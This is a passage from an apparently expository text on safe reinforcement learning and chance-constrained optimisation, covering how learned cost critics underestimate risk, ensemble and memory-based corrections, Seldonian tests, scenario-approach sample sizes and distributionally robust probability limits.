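Many programs choose from a continuous range of actions and never calculate the minimum. They use an actor–critic method, in which the policy (the actor) changes a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the critic's prediction. Gao and colleagues adapt an earlier result about rewards to this case. Let π be the policy after a small step guided by the true costs, and π̂ the policy after a small step guided by the critic. If Q̂ is the average predicted cost and Q* the average true cost, then

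Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q*(π) ≤ Q*(π̂)

The first inequality holds because π̂ is better according to the critic, and the last because π is better according to the true costs. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not overestimate the cost of π on average. The critic therefore underestimates the cost of the policy that the program adopts.

Once the program appears to meet its limit, it switches to pursuing reward. As happens with any limit on estimated risk, it then tends to choose high-reward actions whose costs the critic has underestimated.

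### Comparing predictions with actual costs

Gao and colleagues tested two standard methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits how far each update can move the policy, and PID Lagrangian adjusts the penalty on cost according to the current size of violations and the trend in past ones. At various points in training, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and compared the result with the critic's prediction. The critic's predictions were consistently and substantially too low under both methods.

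Wu and colleagues found the same problem in a version of soft actor-critic, a widely used learning method, that enforces its limit through a Lagrange multiplier. On two example tasks, the critic severely underestimated costs compared with averages over 100 episodes, and the policy often broke the limit. The method is off-policy (it reuses data from earlier policies), so its critic often has to predict the cost of actions that the data cover poorly.

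Both comparisons show that the critics predicted too little cost, but neither separates the effect of minimising noisy predictions from that of slow learning. A critic whose predictions start near zero will underestimate high costs until it has learned about them. Gao and colleagues similarly note in an appendix that a random starting value is likely to be too low in high-cost regions.

### Upper bounds from several critics

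Wu and colleagues replace the single prediction with an upper bound from an ensemble, a group of critics that make separate predictions:

upper bound = average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

The experiments used four or six critics, with k set to 0.5 in all but one task. Without the added term (k = 0), violations were much more frequent, and in two tasks the policy never settled within the limit. A larger k generally lowered costs, but too large a value also lowered reward.

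One problem with a large k is that the program avoids actions merely because the critics disagree about them. Wu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows with the square of any excess over the limit, which keeps the policy from swinging back and forth across it. The policy then collects more data near the limit, so the critics come to agree there and the upper bound moves closer to the true cost. Without this penalty, reward and cost fluctuated severely.

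They also tested the method on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the program bid for advertising space and had to meet each advertiser's target return. Its violation rates were 18% in the third week and 17% in the fourth, compared with 19.5% to 23% for four other methods. Advertisers' total payments were more than twice as high as under any of the others. Caution did not reduce the objective here, but violations were still common.

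One of the four alternatives limits CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes instead of expected cost, and it also did worse than the ensemble method on the simulated benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the method has to learn the variance of the cost, an estimate they found less stable than the spread of an ensemble. A more cautious risk measure does not help much if the program cannot estimate it reliably.

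### Errors that all the critics share

All the critics in Wu and colleagues' ensemble learn from the same data and have the same structure, differing only in their random initial weights. The standard deviation of their predictions therefore reflects the errors on which they differ and omits any error they share.

Suppose a policy's true cost is 30 and the limit is 25. Six critics share an error of −9, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. Their average prediction is about 21. With k = 0.5, the upper bound is about 22, so the policy appears to meet the limit. The bound would reach 25 only if k were about 2.3.

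If every critic predicts zero cost for a dangerous action, no value of k will raise the estimate. This can happen when the data contain no catastrophe, because every critic is trained on costs of zero and learns to predict zero for the situations in the data. The critics' predictions may still differ in unfamiliar situations, where their initial weights matter more. An ensemble can therefore give a high estimate for a new situation and still give a low one for a familiar action that could, in rare cases, lead to disaster. Wu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in a button-pressing task with sparse costs, where the upper bound did not exceed the true cost early in training.

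Another approach is to use the highest prediction from the ensemble. In the robot example, if two critics had independent errors, using the higher prediction would reduce the shortfall at each step from 0.85 to about 0.13. The average predicted cost of the whole route would be 28.7, which is correctly above the limit. If both critics had identical errors, the prediction would stay at 21.5.

Gao and colleagues found in two navigation tasks that using the higher of two networks' predictions reduced the underestimation of cost but did not remove it. They attribute what remained to correlation between the networks. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the highest prediction from an ensemble of critics, and describes this as a heuristic that makes underestimates less likely when the critics disagree.

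### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' own method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an extra cost when the program approaches states that were unsafe before. The memory holds states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. For each new state, MICE finds the ten nearest states in memory, adds up their similarities to it and takes the square root. The similarity between two states at distance l is

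0.001 / (l² + 0.001)

A stored state identical to the new one therefore adds 1 to the sum, while one at a distance of 0.1 adds about 0.09. MICE then normalises the result and multiplies it by a factor β, which rises when the critic underestimates the costs of recent runs and falls when it overestimates them.

The tests covered four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a simulated robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Gao and colleagues trained each method for ten million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. MICE exceeded the cost limit much less often than the alternatives while earning similar or higher rewards, and it had no violations in the running tasks. Its cost predictions also moved close to the true costs during training.

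The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Gao and colleagues prove that each update leaves the expected cost at or below

d − I + √(2φ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where d is the limit, I is the total extra cost from the memory and φ is the permitted size of each policy update. The quantity ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change expected future cost in any one state. With φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the last term is about 1,400ε. If ε is only 0.1, that term is 140, compared with a limit of 25.

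### Why adding a constant did not help

Gao and colleagues tried a simpler correction, adding a constant of 3, 5 or 15 to the cost in place of the extra cost from the memory. Rewards fell, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3.

Adding a constant raises the predictions for all actions equally, so it can correct their level but not their ranking. In the robot example, adding 8.5 to the final prediction would correct it on average, because every route has the same cost and the same bias. In a more realistic task, the critic may underestimate dangerous states much more than harmless ones. A constant large enough to correct the dangerous states then makes the harmless ones look dangerous too.

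A large constant could also increase violations by making every policy appear to exceed the limit. A solver such as CPO then updates the policy only to reduce predicted cost, which selects more strongly for policies whose cost is underestimated. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and some of the difference between 3 and 5 may be due to chance.

### Training a critic to overestimate

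*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a critic meant to overestimate the danger of whatever the policy is about to try. The critic predicts the probability of failure from a signal that is 1 if the robot fails and 0 otherwise. Besides fitting the critic to the data, training raises its predictions for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data.

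The program also checks each action before taking it. It draws up to 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted probability of failure, even if none is below the required threshold. This favours actions whose risk is underestimated. If all 100 candidates were equally dangerous and the errors were independent and normal, the selection would lower the chosen prediction by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average. The deliberate overestimate would have to be larger than this for the chosen prediction to still be too high on average. Similar actions probably share much of their error, which would make the effect smaller.

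Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots in five environments, where failures included falling over or toppling a block. They set the limit on the probability of failure at 0.03 and used four random seeds. Their method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards. An ensemble-based critic also reached a failure rate near zero, but later in training.

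Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with a limit of zero, there were still quite a few failures, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The method also learns partly from failures, and the researchers say that a program that starts without other data must fail a few times. Their bound on the probability of failure contains the same kind of term as the bound for MICE. With the same settings, that term alone is above 1 unless ε is below about 0.0007, and a bound above 1 does not limit the probability.

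### Learning only from records

A program can avoid failures during training by learning from existing records, but it then cannot check the critic by trying actions. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, explain underestimated costs in the same way as Gao and colleagues. Their method keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, trains the critic to predict high costs and uses an ensemble upper bound to decide whether the policy is safe.

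The table compares it with Constraints Penalized Q-Learning (CPQ), an earlier method that assigns high costs to unsafe and unfamiliar actions. A reward of 0 matches the reward of the worst run in the records, and 1 matches that of the best. A cost of 1 is the limit.

| Running task | Reward, Guo and colleagues | Cost, Guo and colleagues | Reward, CPQ | Cost, CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 | 0.89 | −1.01 | 0.00 |
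| Half-cheetah | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 14.7 |
| Hopper | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Walker | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.96 |

In the ant task, CPQ met the limit but earned less than the worst recorded run. In the half-cheetah task, it far exceeded the limit despite its pessimism. A method can therefore be too pessimistic in one task and not pessimistic enough in another. Guo and colleagues' method met the limit in all four tasks, but they say that avoiding all violations remains difficult, especially when learning from fixed records.

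*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) also raises the predicted cost of unsafe and unfamiliar actions, by requiring the average predicted cost of these actions to be at least a threshold. This can discourage an action even if the records contain no example of the harm it would cause. But the program has to classify the action as unsafe or unfamiliar, and somebody has to choose the threshold.

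### What these benchmarks leave out

Most of these experiments limit moderate costs that occur often. In Gao and colleagues' tests, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and the limit is an average cost of 25. If each unsafe step costs 1, a policy at the limit averages 25 unsafe steps per full-length episode. The critic is therefore trained on thousands of examples of the costs it has to predict. In some of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the cost is the robot's speed, so nearly every step provides information about the cost.

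Ten million training steps amount to about 10,000 full-length episodes. If a policy caused a catastrophe in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, training would include only one on average, with about a 37% chance of none. MICE would have nothing to store in its memory until a catastrophe occurred. The test for underestimation would usually fail to detect it too, because its 1,000 episodes would probably contain no catastrophe, and a critic that always predicted zero would then appear perfectly accurate.

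Bharadhwaj and colleagues come closer to the problem of rare catastrophes because they limit the probability of failure, but a policy at their limit of 0.03 would still fail about 15 times in 500 episodes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes how the same formulation could apply to deaths in intensive care, bankruptcies and blackouts. Existing solvers can handle such a limit if it is written as an expected cost, but the critic still needs examples of these events to learn from.

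*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes another difficulty with sparse signals. In its experiments with a simulated vehicle, the program receives a reward for safety only at the end of a run, and only if the vehicle has reached its target. This can make learning slow or unstable, according to the paper. The researchers therefore first trained the vehicle to be as safe as possible, then adjusted the weight on safety until the vehicle's safety was close to the required level. The learned routes were cautious, possibly because training had started from the safest policy. Learning from sparse signals therefore does not always lead to too much risk.

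### Cost models for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. Safe RLHF adds a cost model trained on people's judgements about which answers are harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the resulting problem as maximising the expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, while keeping the expected learned cost at or below a limit τ.

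Like any limit on an average, this one can allow rare, very harmful answers even if the cost model is perfect. Suppose τ is zero and harmless answers have negative costs. If 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets the limit.

The cost model can also be wrong about individual answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives examples of safe answers that the Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70. A model trained directly on "safe" and "unsafe" labels scored the same answers at 0.05 and 0.35. The paper attributes the errors to training on pairs of answers, where the model has to give one answer a higher cost even when both are harmless. Comparisons alone determine only the differences between scores, but a limit depends on their absolute level. The cost model was too strict in these examples, but they are few and selected, so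 they do not show how often it is too lenient.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on expected cost with a requirement that the limit hold with high probability. Its comparison of training methods plots the helpfulness and harmfulness of individual answers, as scored by the researchers' own trained reward and cost models. If the cost model wrongly rates a harmful answer as harmless, the plot also shows that answer as harmless.

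## Tests and sample sizes that allow for the search

The learning programs in the last section evaluated each chosen policy with the same predictions they had used to choose it. An operator can avoid this by testing the chosen policy on data that the search didn't use. The operator can also collect enough data beforehand to make the estimates for all the policies reliable at once.

### A fresh test of the chosen policy

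After the search, the operator can run the chosen policy n more times and accept it only if no catastrophe occurs. A policy whose catastrophe probability is above the limit ε passes this test with a probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is 5% when n is about 3/ε, by the same calculation as for a clean record. With ε = 0.001, the test takes 2,995 runs. It takes the same number whether the search compared three policies or a million, because being lucky in the search doesn't make a policy more likely to be lucky in new runs.

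An unsafe policy has at most a 5% chance of passing, but unsafe policies can make up more than 5% of those that pass. Suppose nine searches in ten end with a policy whose p is 0.0011, just over the limit, and the rest end with one whose p is 0.0001. The unsafe policies pass 3.7% of the time and the safe ones 74%, but the unsafe ones are so much more common that they make up 31% of the policies that pass. Unsafe policies that pass are likely to be only slightly over the limit, since a policy with p = 0.01 would pass about once in 12 trillion tests.

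Requiring zero catastrophes also rejects many safe policies. The earlier policy with p = 0.0005, for example, passes only 22% of the time. If the operator instead allows up to ten catastrophes in 17,000 runs, that policy passes 76% of the time, and an unsafe policy still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

If a policy fails the test and the operator searches for another one to test, the risk of passing an unsafe policy grows. Each unsafe policy has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes can reach 40% after ten of them and 90% after 45. An operator who keeps testing until a policy passes is searching again, and this search favours policies that get lucky in the test.

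The operator can prevent this by fixing the maximum number of attempts in advance and dividing the 5% among them. With ten attempts, each test needs about 5,300 runs. The operator can reuse the same simulated conditions for every attempt, provided that the only feedback is whether the policy passed. Until the first pass, that feedback is always "failed", so the test data do not influence which policies the operator tries. If the operator adjusts the policy to avoid the failures seen in a test, the test data become part of the search.

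### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build a test of this kind into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where g(θ) ≤ 0 means that solution θ is acceptable, and a permitted failure probability δ. If a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns for data D, the algorithm must satisfy

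P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Only the data are random here, so the algorithm may return an unacceptable solution for at most a share δ of the data sets it could receive. For an operator with a chance constraint, g would be p − ε.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to choose a single candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test. It uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is at most zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the operator can keep the existing policy.

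In one experiment, the Seldonian algorithm adjusted how much insulin a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes injected before meals, under the constraint that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common. Thomas and colleagues compared it with a similar algorithm that had no such constraint but penalised low blood sugar in its objective. Over 200 trials, the algorithm with the penalty often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found improvements with only one to five months of data.

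Such a small amount of data can be enough because every simulated day gives a measurement of low blood sugar. For rare catastrophes, the choice of confidence bound is critical. Thomas and colleagues mention two standard tools, Student's t-test and Hoeffding's inequality. The t-test's upper bound is the sample average plus a multiple of the sample's standard deviation. If no catastrophe occurs in the test, the average and standard deviation are both zero, so the policy passes however short the test was. In the earlier example with 200 runs, a policy with ten times the permitted risk would still pass 13% of the time, even if δ was 5%. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms "quasi-Seldonian" if they rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as the normal approximation behind the t-test.

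Hoeffding's inequality does not have this flaw, but it does not account for the small variance of rare events. At ε = 0.001 it requires about 1.5 million clean runs, compared with 2,995 for the exact calculation above.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the same design to language models. While choosing the candidate, the method adds an inflated margin to the average cost, because repeated evaluation on the same data would otherwise overstate the candidate's chance of passing. The final test uses prompts held back from training, but the same learned cost model scores the answers in both stages. Testing on new prompts corrects for a candidate that happened to do well on the earlier ones, but it doesn't correct for errors in the cost model, so the guarantee applies only to the learned cost, not to actual harm.

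### Covering every option at once

An operator may want a guarantee for all K policies, perhaps because somebody else will later choose among the approved ones. Suppose the operator runs each policy n times and approves those with no catastrophes. An unsafe policy passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Therefore

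P(any unsafe policy passes) ≤ K e^(−εn)

and this is at most δ if

n ≥ log(K/δ)/ε

The table gives the runs per policy for δ = 0.05.

| Number of policies K | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,900 | 99,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,680 | 16,800 | 168,000 |

Searching a million policies instead of one multiplies the required number of runs by only 5.6, whereas making the limit a hundred times stricter multiplies it by a hundred. Covering the sampling error that a larger search exploits therefore takes far fewer extra runs than covering rarer catastrophes.

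The union bound does not require the policies' results to be independent, so if the operator can replay the same recorded conditions for every policy, 16,800 sets of conditions are enough for a million policies. If every policy needs its own runs, the total is 16.8 billion, and it takes far fewer runs to search with rough estimates and then give the chosen policy a fresh test. The longer test also rejects more safe policies. A policy with p = 0.0001 has a 19% chance of completing 16,800 runs without a catastrophe, compared with 74% for 2,995 runs.

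For very large sets of policies, even the logarithm of K is too big. A neural network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can take 2^16,000,000 forms. The logarithm of this number is about 11 million. At ε = 0.001, the union bound therefore requires about 11 billion runs, while a fresh test of one trained network still takes 2,995.

### Continuous choices and the scenario approach

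If a policy has continuous settings, K is infinite and the union bound gives no guarantee. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) showed that a guarantee is still possible for convex problems. The scenario approach draws N random scenarios, such as N days of electricity demand, and finds the cheapest decision that meets the requirement in all of them. Here, convexity means that if two decisions are acceptable in a scenario, any blend of them is too.

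Let d be the number of decision variables. In a convex problem, at most d of the N scenarios are "support" scenarios, whose removal would change the best decision. If we draw one more scenario and the current decision fails in it, the best decision has to change, so the new scenario is a support scenario of the enlarged problem. At most d of the N + 1 scenarios are support scenarios, and each scenario is equally likely to have been drawn last, so the chosen decision's probability of failure is at most d/(N + 1) on average.

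This average could still conceal some very unlucky samples. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

P(true failure probability > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d failures in N trials if each trial fails with probability ε. With d = 1 it is (1 − ε)^N, the same as for a single policy in a fresh test. The bound is exact for problems that always have d support scenarios, so tightening it requires further assumptions. One of the paper's examples is to find the narrowest strip that contains all of 1,650 random points in a plane. Three numbers describe the strip, so d = 3, and the strip contains at least 99% of the underlying distribution with a confidence of about 99.999%.

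Choi and colleagues quote a simpler condition that is sufficient for the same guarantee:

N ≥ (2/ε)(log(1/β) + d)

β is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails, like δ above. With ε = 0.001, d = 10 and β = 10^−6, this formula requires about 47,600 scenarios, while the sum in the previous formula requires about 32,700. Dividing β by ten adds about 4,600 scenarios to the 47,600, but dividing ε by ten multiplies the 47,600 by ten.

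The result depends on convexity, so it does not apply if an operator numbers a million unrelated policies and treats the choice among them as one decision variable. Policy 4 lies between policies 3 and 5 but may be dangerous when both of those are safe. Using the convex formula anyway, with d = 1, would give only 3,000 scenarios for 95% confidence, whereas the union bound requires 16,800. Even for convex problems, the guarantee covers only the best decision that passes all the scenarios, while the union bound covers every passing decision on a finite list. An engineer who prefers a decision other than the best one therefore needs a separate test.

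Every scenario also adds a constraint for the solver, which limits how many scenarios the operator can use. Calafiore and Campi therefore suggest checking the finished solution on a new batch of scenarios. This check involves no optimisation, so the batch can be much larger.

An agent may have to be very cautious to succeed in every scenario. In the earlier example, an agent with exposure x to a shock Z suffers a catastrophe if xZ exceeds 1. With ε = 0.001 and β = 10^−6, the exact formula requires about 13,800 scenarios, and the agent chooses the largest x that survives the worst of them. The true probability of catastrophe is then typically about 0.00005, a twentieth of the limit. The agent takes about 70% of the permitted exposure if Z is exponential, but only 22% if Z follows a power law with exponent 2.

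In *Optimization Under Rare Events*, Blanchet and colleagues study an older sample-size formula, which grows slightly faster than 1/ε. With power-law tails, the profit it allows falls to a vanishing share of the best achievable profit as ε goes to zero. (They claim the same for light tails, but their own limit theorems imply that the share approaches 1 there.)

### Fewer scenarios for rare events

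Knowledge of the tail can greatly reduce the number of scenarios. The method that Blanchet and colleagues proposed in 2020 for heavy tails begins by constructing an event C that contains every scenario in which any decision worth considering could fail. Since

P(failure) = P(C) × P(failure given C)

the operator can draw scenarios only from C and apply a looser limit to them. If C has a probability of 0.01 and ε is 0.001, the limit within C is 0.1. With d = 10 and β = 10^−6, the simple formula then requires about 480 scenarios instead of 47,600. As long as P(C) shrinks in proportion to ε, the number of scenarios stays bounded however strict the limit becomes.

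In return, the operator needs a good model of the tail to calculate P(C). If the operator assumes a tail exponent of 3 when the true exponent is 2, as in the earlier example, a calculated P(C) of 0.01 would really be 0.046.

Choi and colleagues use ordinary scenarios but make the requirement in each one stricter. For example, a portfolio whose loss must not exceed 1,000 has to keep it below 1,000/s in every sampled scenario, for some s above 1. To see why this works, suppose that P(Z > z) = exp(−z^α), where α is the tail index. Then

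P(Z > z) = P(Z > z/s)^(s^α)

so an operator who keeps the probability of the smaller shock below ε^(1/s^α) also keeps the probability of the full-sized one below ε. With ε = 0.001, α = 2 and s = 1.2, the limit for the smaller shock is about 0.0083. For one decision variable and β = 0.01, the required number of scenarios falls from 11,211 to 1,359. In tests on a portfolio of 20 assets and the design of a supporting column, with limits down to 10^−5, the solutions had estimated failure probabilities below the limit and were slightly more cautious than those from the standard approach.

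The calculation depends on using the right tail index. If the tail is exponential (α = 1), keeping the probability of the smaller shock at 0.0083 gives the full-sized shock a probability of 0.0032. Under a power law with exponent 2, which the method's assumptions exclude, that probability is 0.0057, nearly six times the limit. Even with the right index, the guarantee holds only as ε goes to zero and only on a logarithmic scale. For instance, if the limit ε is 10^−6, a true probability of ε^0.9 would be about four times the limit, and the theorem rules this out only once ε is below some unspecified value.

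### Correcting the bias with a formula

An analyst can also calculate how optimistic the search has made an estimate and add that amount back. Suppose the task is to choose a number x that minimises the average of (x − ξ)², where ξ is an uncertain quantity with variance σ². The best choice for a sample of n observations is the sample mean. Its average squared error is σ²(1 − 1/n) within the sample but σ²(1 + 1/n) on new data. The sample figure is therefore too low by 2σ²/n, which the analyst can estimate from the same data.

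*Optimizer's Information Criterion* extends this idea to many other decision rules, including constrained and robust ones. Its criterion generalises the Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models, and removes the largest part of the bias when samples are large. Unlike a test on fresh data, it lets the analyst use all the data to choose the decision.

The paper tests its criterion for choosing how cautious a robust optimisation should be on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations. The raw sample average underestimated the cost. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the decision to four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, overestimated the cost because each fit used fewer observations. The criterion was accurate enough to identify the best setting. Leaving out one observation at a time worked about as well but required solving the problem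 again for each observation.

Unlike Bayesian shrinkage, the criterion needs no prior. But it corrects the average cost and does not provide an upper confidence bound, so it cannot replace a safety test. It is also limited when the harm is rare. If the sample contains no catastrophe, the data provide no information about how the cost of one varies, so the correction doesn't account for that variation.

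### Data from the wrong distribution

Calafiore and Campi point out that their method uses the probability distribution P both to generate the scenarios and to measure how likely a decision is to fail. Their bound holds for any P, so the operator doesn't need to know P, but the bound limits only the probability of failure under P. Fresh tests and the union bound have the same restriction, and the Optimizer's Information Criterion assumes independent observations from the true distribution.

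If the simulator leaves out ice storms, a policy that fails only in ice storms will pass any number of fresh runs or scenarios. Keeping the test data separate does not help, because the same simulator generates them.

Real-world tests would include ice storms, but collecting 3,000 days without a catastrophe would take more than eight years, and conditions may change in that time. Thomas and colleagues also state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. An operator who doubts the data therefore needs a limit that also holds for distributions other than the one that produced it.

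## Robust probability limits built from moments or divergences

A distributionally robust chance constraint is a limit of this kind. The operator picks an ambiguity set, a collection of possible distributions for uncertain conditions such as weather and demand, and permits a policy only if

max over Q in the set of Q(the policy fails) ≤ ε

where Q(the policy fails) is the probability of failure if conditions follow the distribution Q. *Distributionally robust joint chance constraints* gives the usual motive, which is that solutions based on an estimated distribution often break the limit under the true one.

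If the true distribution is in the set, a policy's true probability of failure is at most its highest probability over the set, so every permitted policy meets the limit. This is true however many policies the operator compares and however the operator chooses among them, so the optimizer's curse cannot lead the operator to a permitted policy that exceeds the limit. If the operator builds the set from data by a method that captures the true distribution 95% of the time, then all the permitted policies meet the limit at once with 95% probability, with no correction for the number of policies compared.

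The argument holds only if a single set describes conditions that all the policies face. If the operator instead builds a separate 95% confidence set from each policy's own test record, about 50 of 1,000 sets will fail to contain the true distribution. The search will favour policies whose sets make them look safer than they are, so the operator will need the union bound again.

If the true distribution is outside the set, many policies may still meet the limit, but optimising for reward tends to select ones that don't. For example, leaving ice storms out of the set does no harm if the operator shuts the power line down in cold weather. But keeping the line running earns more, so the operator will choose to do that.

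Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues (2015), in *A distributionally robust perspective on uncertainty quantification and chance constrained programming*, advise choosing a set of distributions that contains the true one with high confidence, allows efficient computation, and is otherwise as small as possible. A larger set is more likely to contain the true distribution but rules out more safe policies.

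### Sets with a known mean and variance

Suppose the operator knows only the mean m and standard deviation s of a policy's loss L, and the policy fails if L exceeds b. If L is at least t standard deviations above its mean, then (L − m + us)² is at least (t + u)²s² for any u ≥ 0. A non-negative quantity reaches a level c with a probability of at most its mean divided by c, so

P(L ≥ m + ts) ≤ E[(L − m + us)²] / ((t + u)²s²) = (1 + u²)/(t + u)²

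The right-hand side is smallest at u = 1/t, where it equals 1/(1 + t²). This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. Setting it equal to ε and solving for t gives the robust limit:

m + √((1 − ε)/ε) × s ≤ b

The operator cannot relax this condition, because one distribution reaches the bound. Its loss is m + ts with probability 1/(1 + t²) and m − s/t otherwise.

If the loss is a weighted sum of uncertain quantities and the policy sets the weights, one mean vector and one covariance matrix determine m and s for every policy, so a single set covers every policy in the search. The table shows how many standard deviations the operator must leave between the mean and b.

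| Limit ε | Normal distribution | Any distribution | Any distribution with a single peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 31.6 | 21.1 |
| 10^−4 | 3.7 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 10^−6 | 4.8 | 1,000 | 667 |

Suppose daily peak demand on a power grid averages 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of 50. At ε = 10^−4, a planner who assumes a normal distribution needs a capacity of 1,186 megawatts, while the robust limit requires 6,000. Under the worst distribution, demand is 999.5 megawatts on all but one day in 10,000 and 6,000 megawatts on that day. If the planner knows that demand can never exceed 1,500 megawatts, that capacity is enough.

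The robust limit also restricts the size of losses. Over all distributions with the same mean and variance, the highest CVaR for the worst share ε of outcomes is again m + √((1 − ε)/ε) × s. A policy that meets the robust limit therefore also has a CVaR of at most b. This prevents an optimiser from meeting the limit by concentrating enormous losses within the permitted probability, which an ordinary chance constraint allows.

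### Shape assumptions and errors in the moments

Most of the distributions that force such large margins look implausible, so an analyst can exclude some of them. If the analyst assumes that the loss is unimodal, meaning that its distribution has a single peak, the margin falls by about a third, as the last column shows. A weaker assumption is that ten uncertain quantities are jointly unimodal around their mean, in the sense that Hanasusanto and colleagues use. The margin for a weighted sum of those quantities at ε = 10^−4 is then about 84 standard deviations, compared with 67 for a unimodal loss. In both cases the margin still grows tenfold each time ε falls a hundredfold.

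Knowing a higher moment helps more. If the loss has the same fourth moment as a normal distribution, a margin of about 13 standard deviations is enough at ε = 10^−4. But when the tails are heavy, the fourth moment is even harder to estimate than the variance. Assuming that the uncertain quantities are independent would also help, but Hanasusanto and colleagues show that this typically makes the problem computationally intractable.

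These margins assume that the mean and variance are correct. Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, allow for errors in both. Their set allows the true mean to differ somewhat from the estimate, and the average squared distance from the estimated mean to be up to γ₂ times the estimated variance. For a single linear constraint, the margin is then at most √(γ₂/ε) estimated standard deviations. With γ₂ = 1.5 and ε = 10^−4, it rises from 100 to about 122. For limits this strict, errors in the mean add almost nothing to the margin.

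Choosing γ₂ is difficult if the data contain no catastrophe. Suppose a policy's ordinary losses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but with probability 0.001 it loses 200. Any loss above b = 150 counts as a failure, and the permitted failure probability ε is 10^−4. The true standard deviation is about 6.4, so the policy violates the robust limit when the moments are correct. But there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test runs contain no catastrophe. In that case the estimated standard deviation is about 1 and the required margin is about 100, so the policy passes with ten times the permitted risk. Setting γ₂ = 2 raises the margin only to 141, so the policy would still pass.

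Searching over portfolios can cause a more extreme failure. If there are more assets than observations, some combinations of long and short positions have an estimated variance of zero. Multiplying that by γ₂ still gives zero, so these positions are riskless under every distribution in the set.

### Limits based on a divergence

An analyst can instead start from a full model P and consider every distribution close to it. A φ-divergence measures closeness by

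Σ p_i φ(q_i/p_i)

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities of outcome i under P and Q, and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the relative entropy KL(Q‖P). The ambiguity set contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius d.

Jiang and Guan show that the robust limit is equivalent to an ordinary limit on P with a smaller permitted probability ε′. To derive this for relative entropy, let a policy fail with probability p under P and q under Q. For a given q, the closest Q to P multiplies the probability of every failing outcome by q/p and that of every other outcome by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Its divergence from P is

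q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This increases as q rises above p, so the highest q in the set is the one at which the expression equals d. That q is at most ε exactly when p is at most ε′, where ε′ is the number below ε that solves

d = ε log(ε/ε′) + (1 − ε) log((1 − ε)/(1 − ε′))

This result does not depend on how a policy fails, so it also covers policies that must meet several requirements at once. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, credits Hu and Hong with a similar result. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) calls the adjusted limit the perturbed risk level and defines it for ambiguity sets more generally.

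The next table gives ε′ for ε = 0.001 under relative entropy and two other divergences that Jiang and Guan solve. The χ² divergence uses φ(t) = (t − 1)², and the variation distance uses φ(t) = |t − 1|.

| Radius d | Relative entropy | χ² divergence | Variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.2 × 10^−4 | 7.3 × 10^−4 | 9.5 × 10^−4 |
| 0.001 | 1.6 × 10^−4 | 3.8 × 10^−4 | 5 × 10^−4 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 × 10^−8 | 8.4 × 10^−5 | no policy passes |

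(The same radius does not represent the same amount of doubt in each column.)

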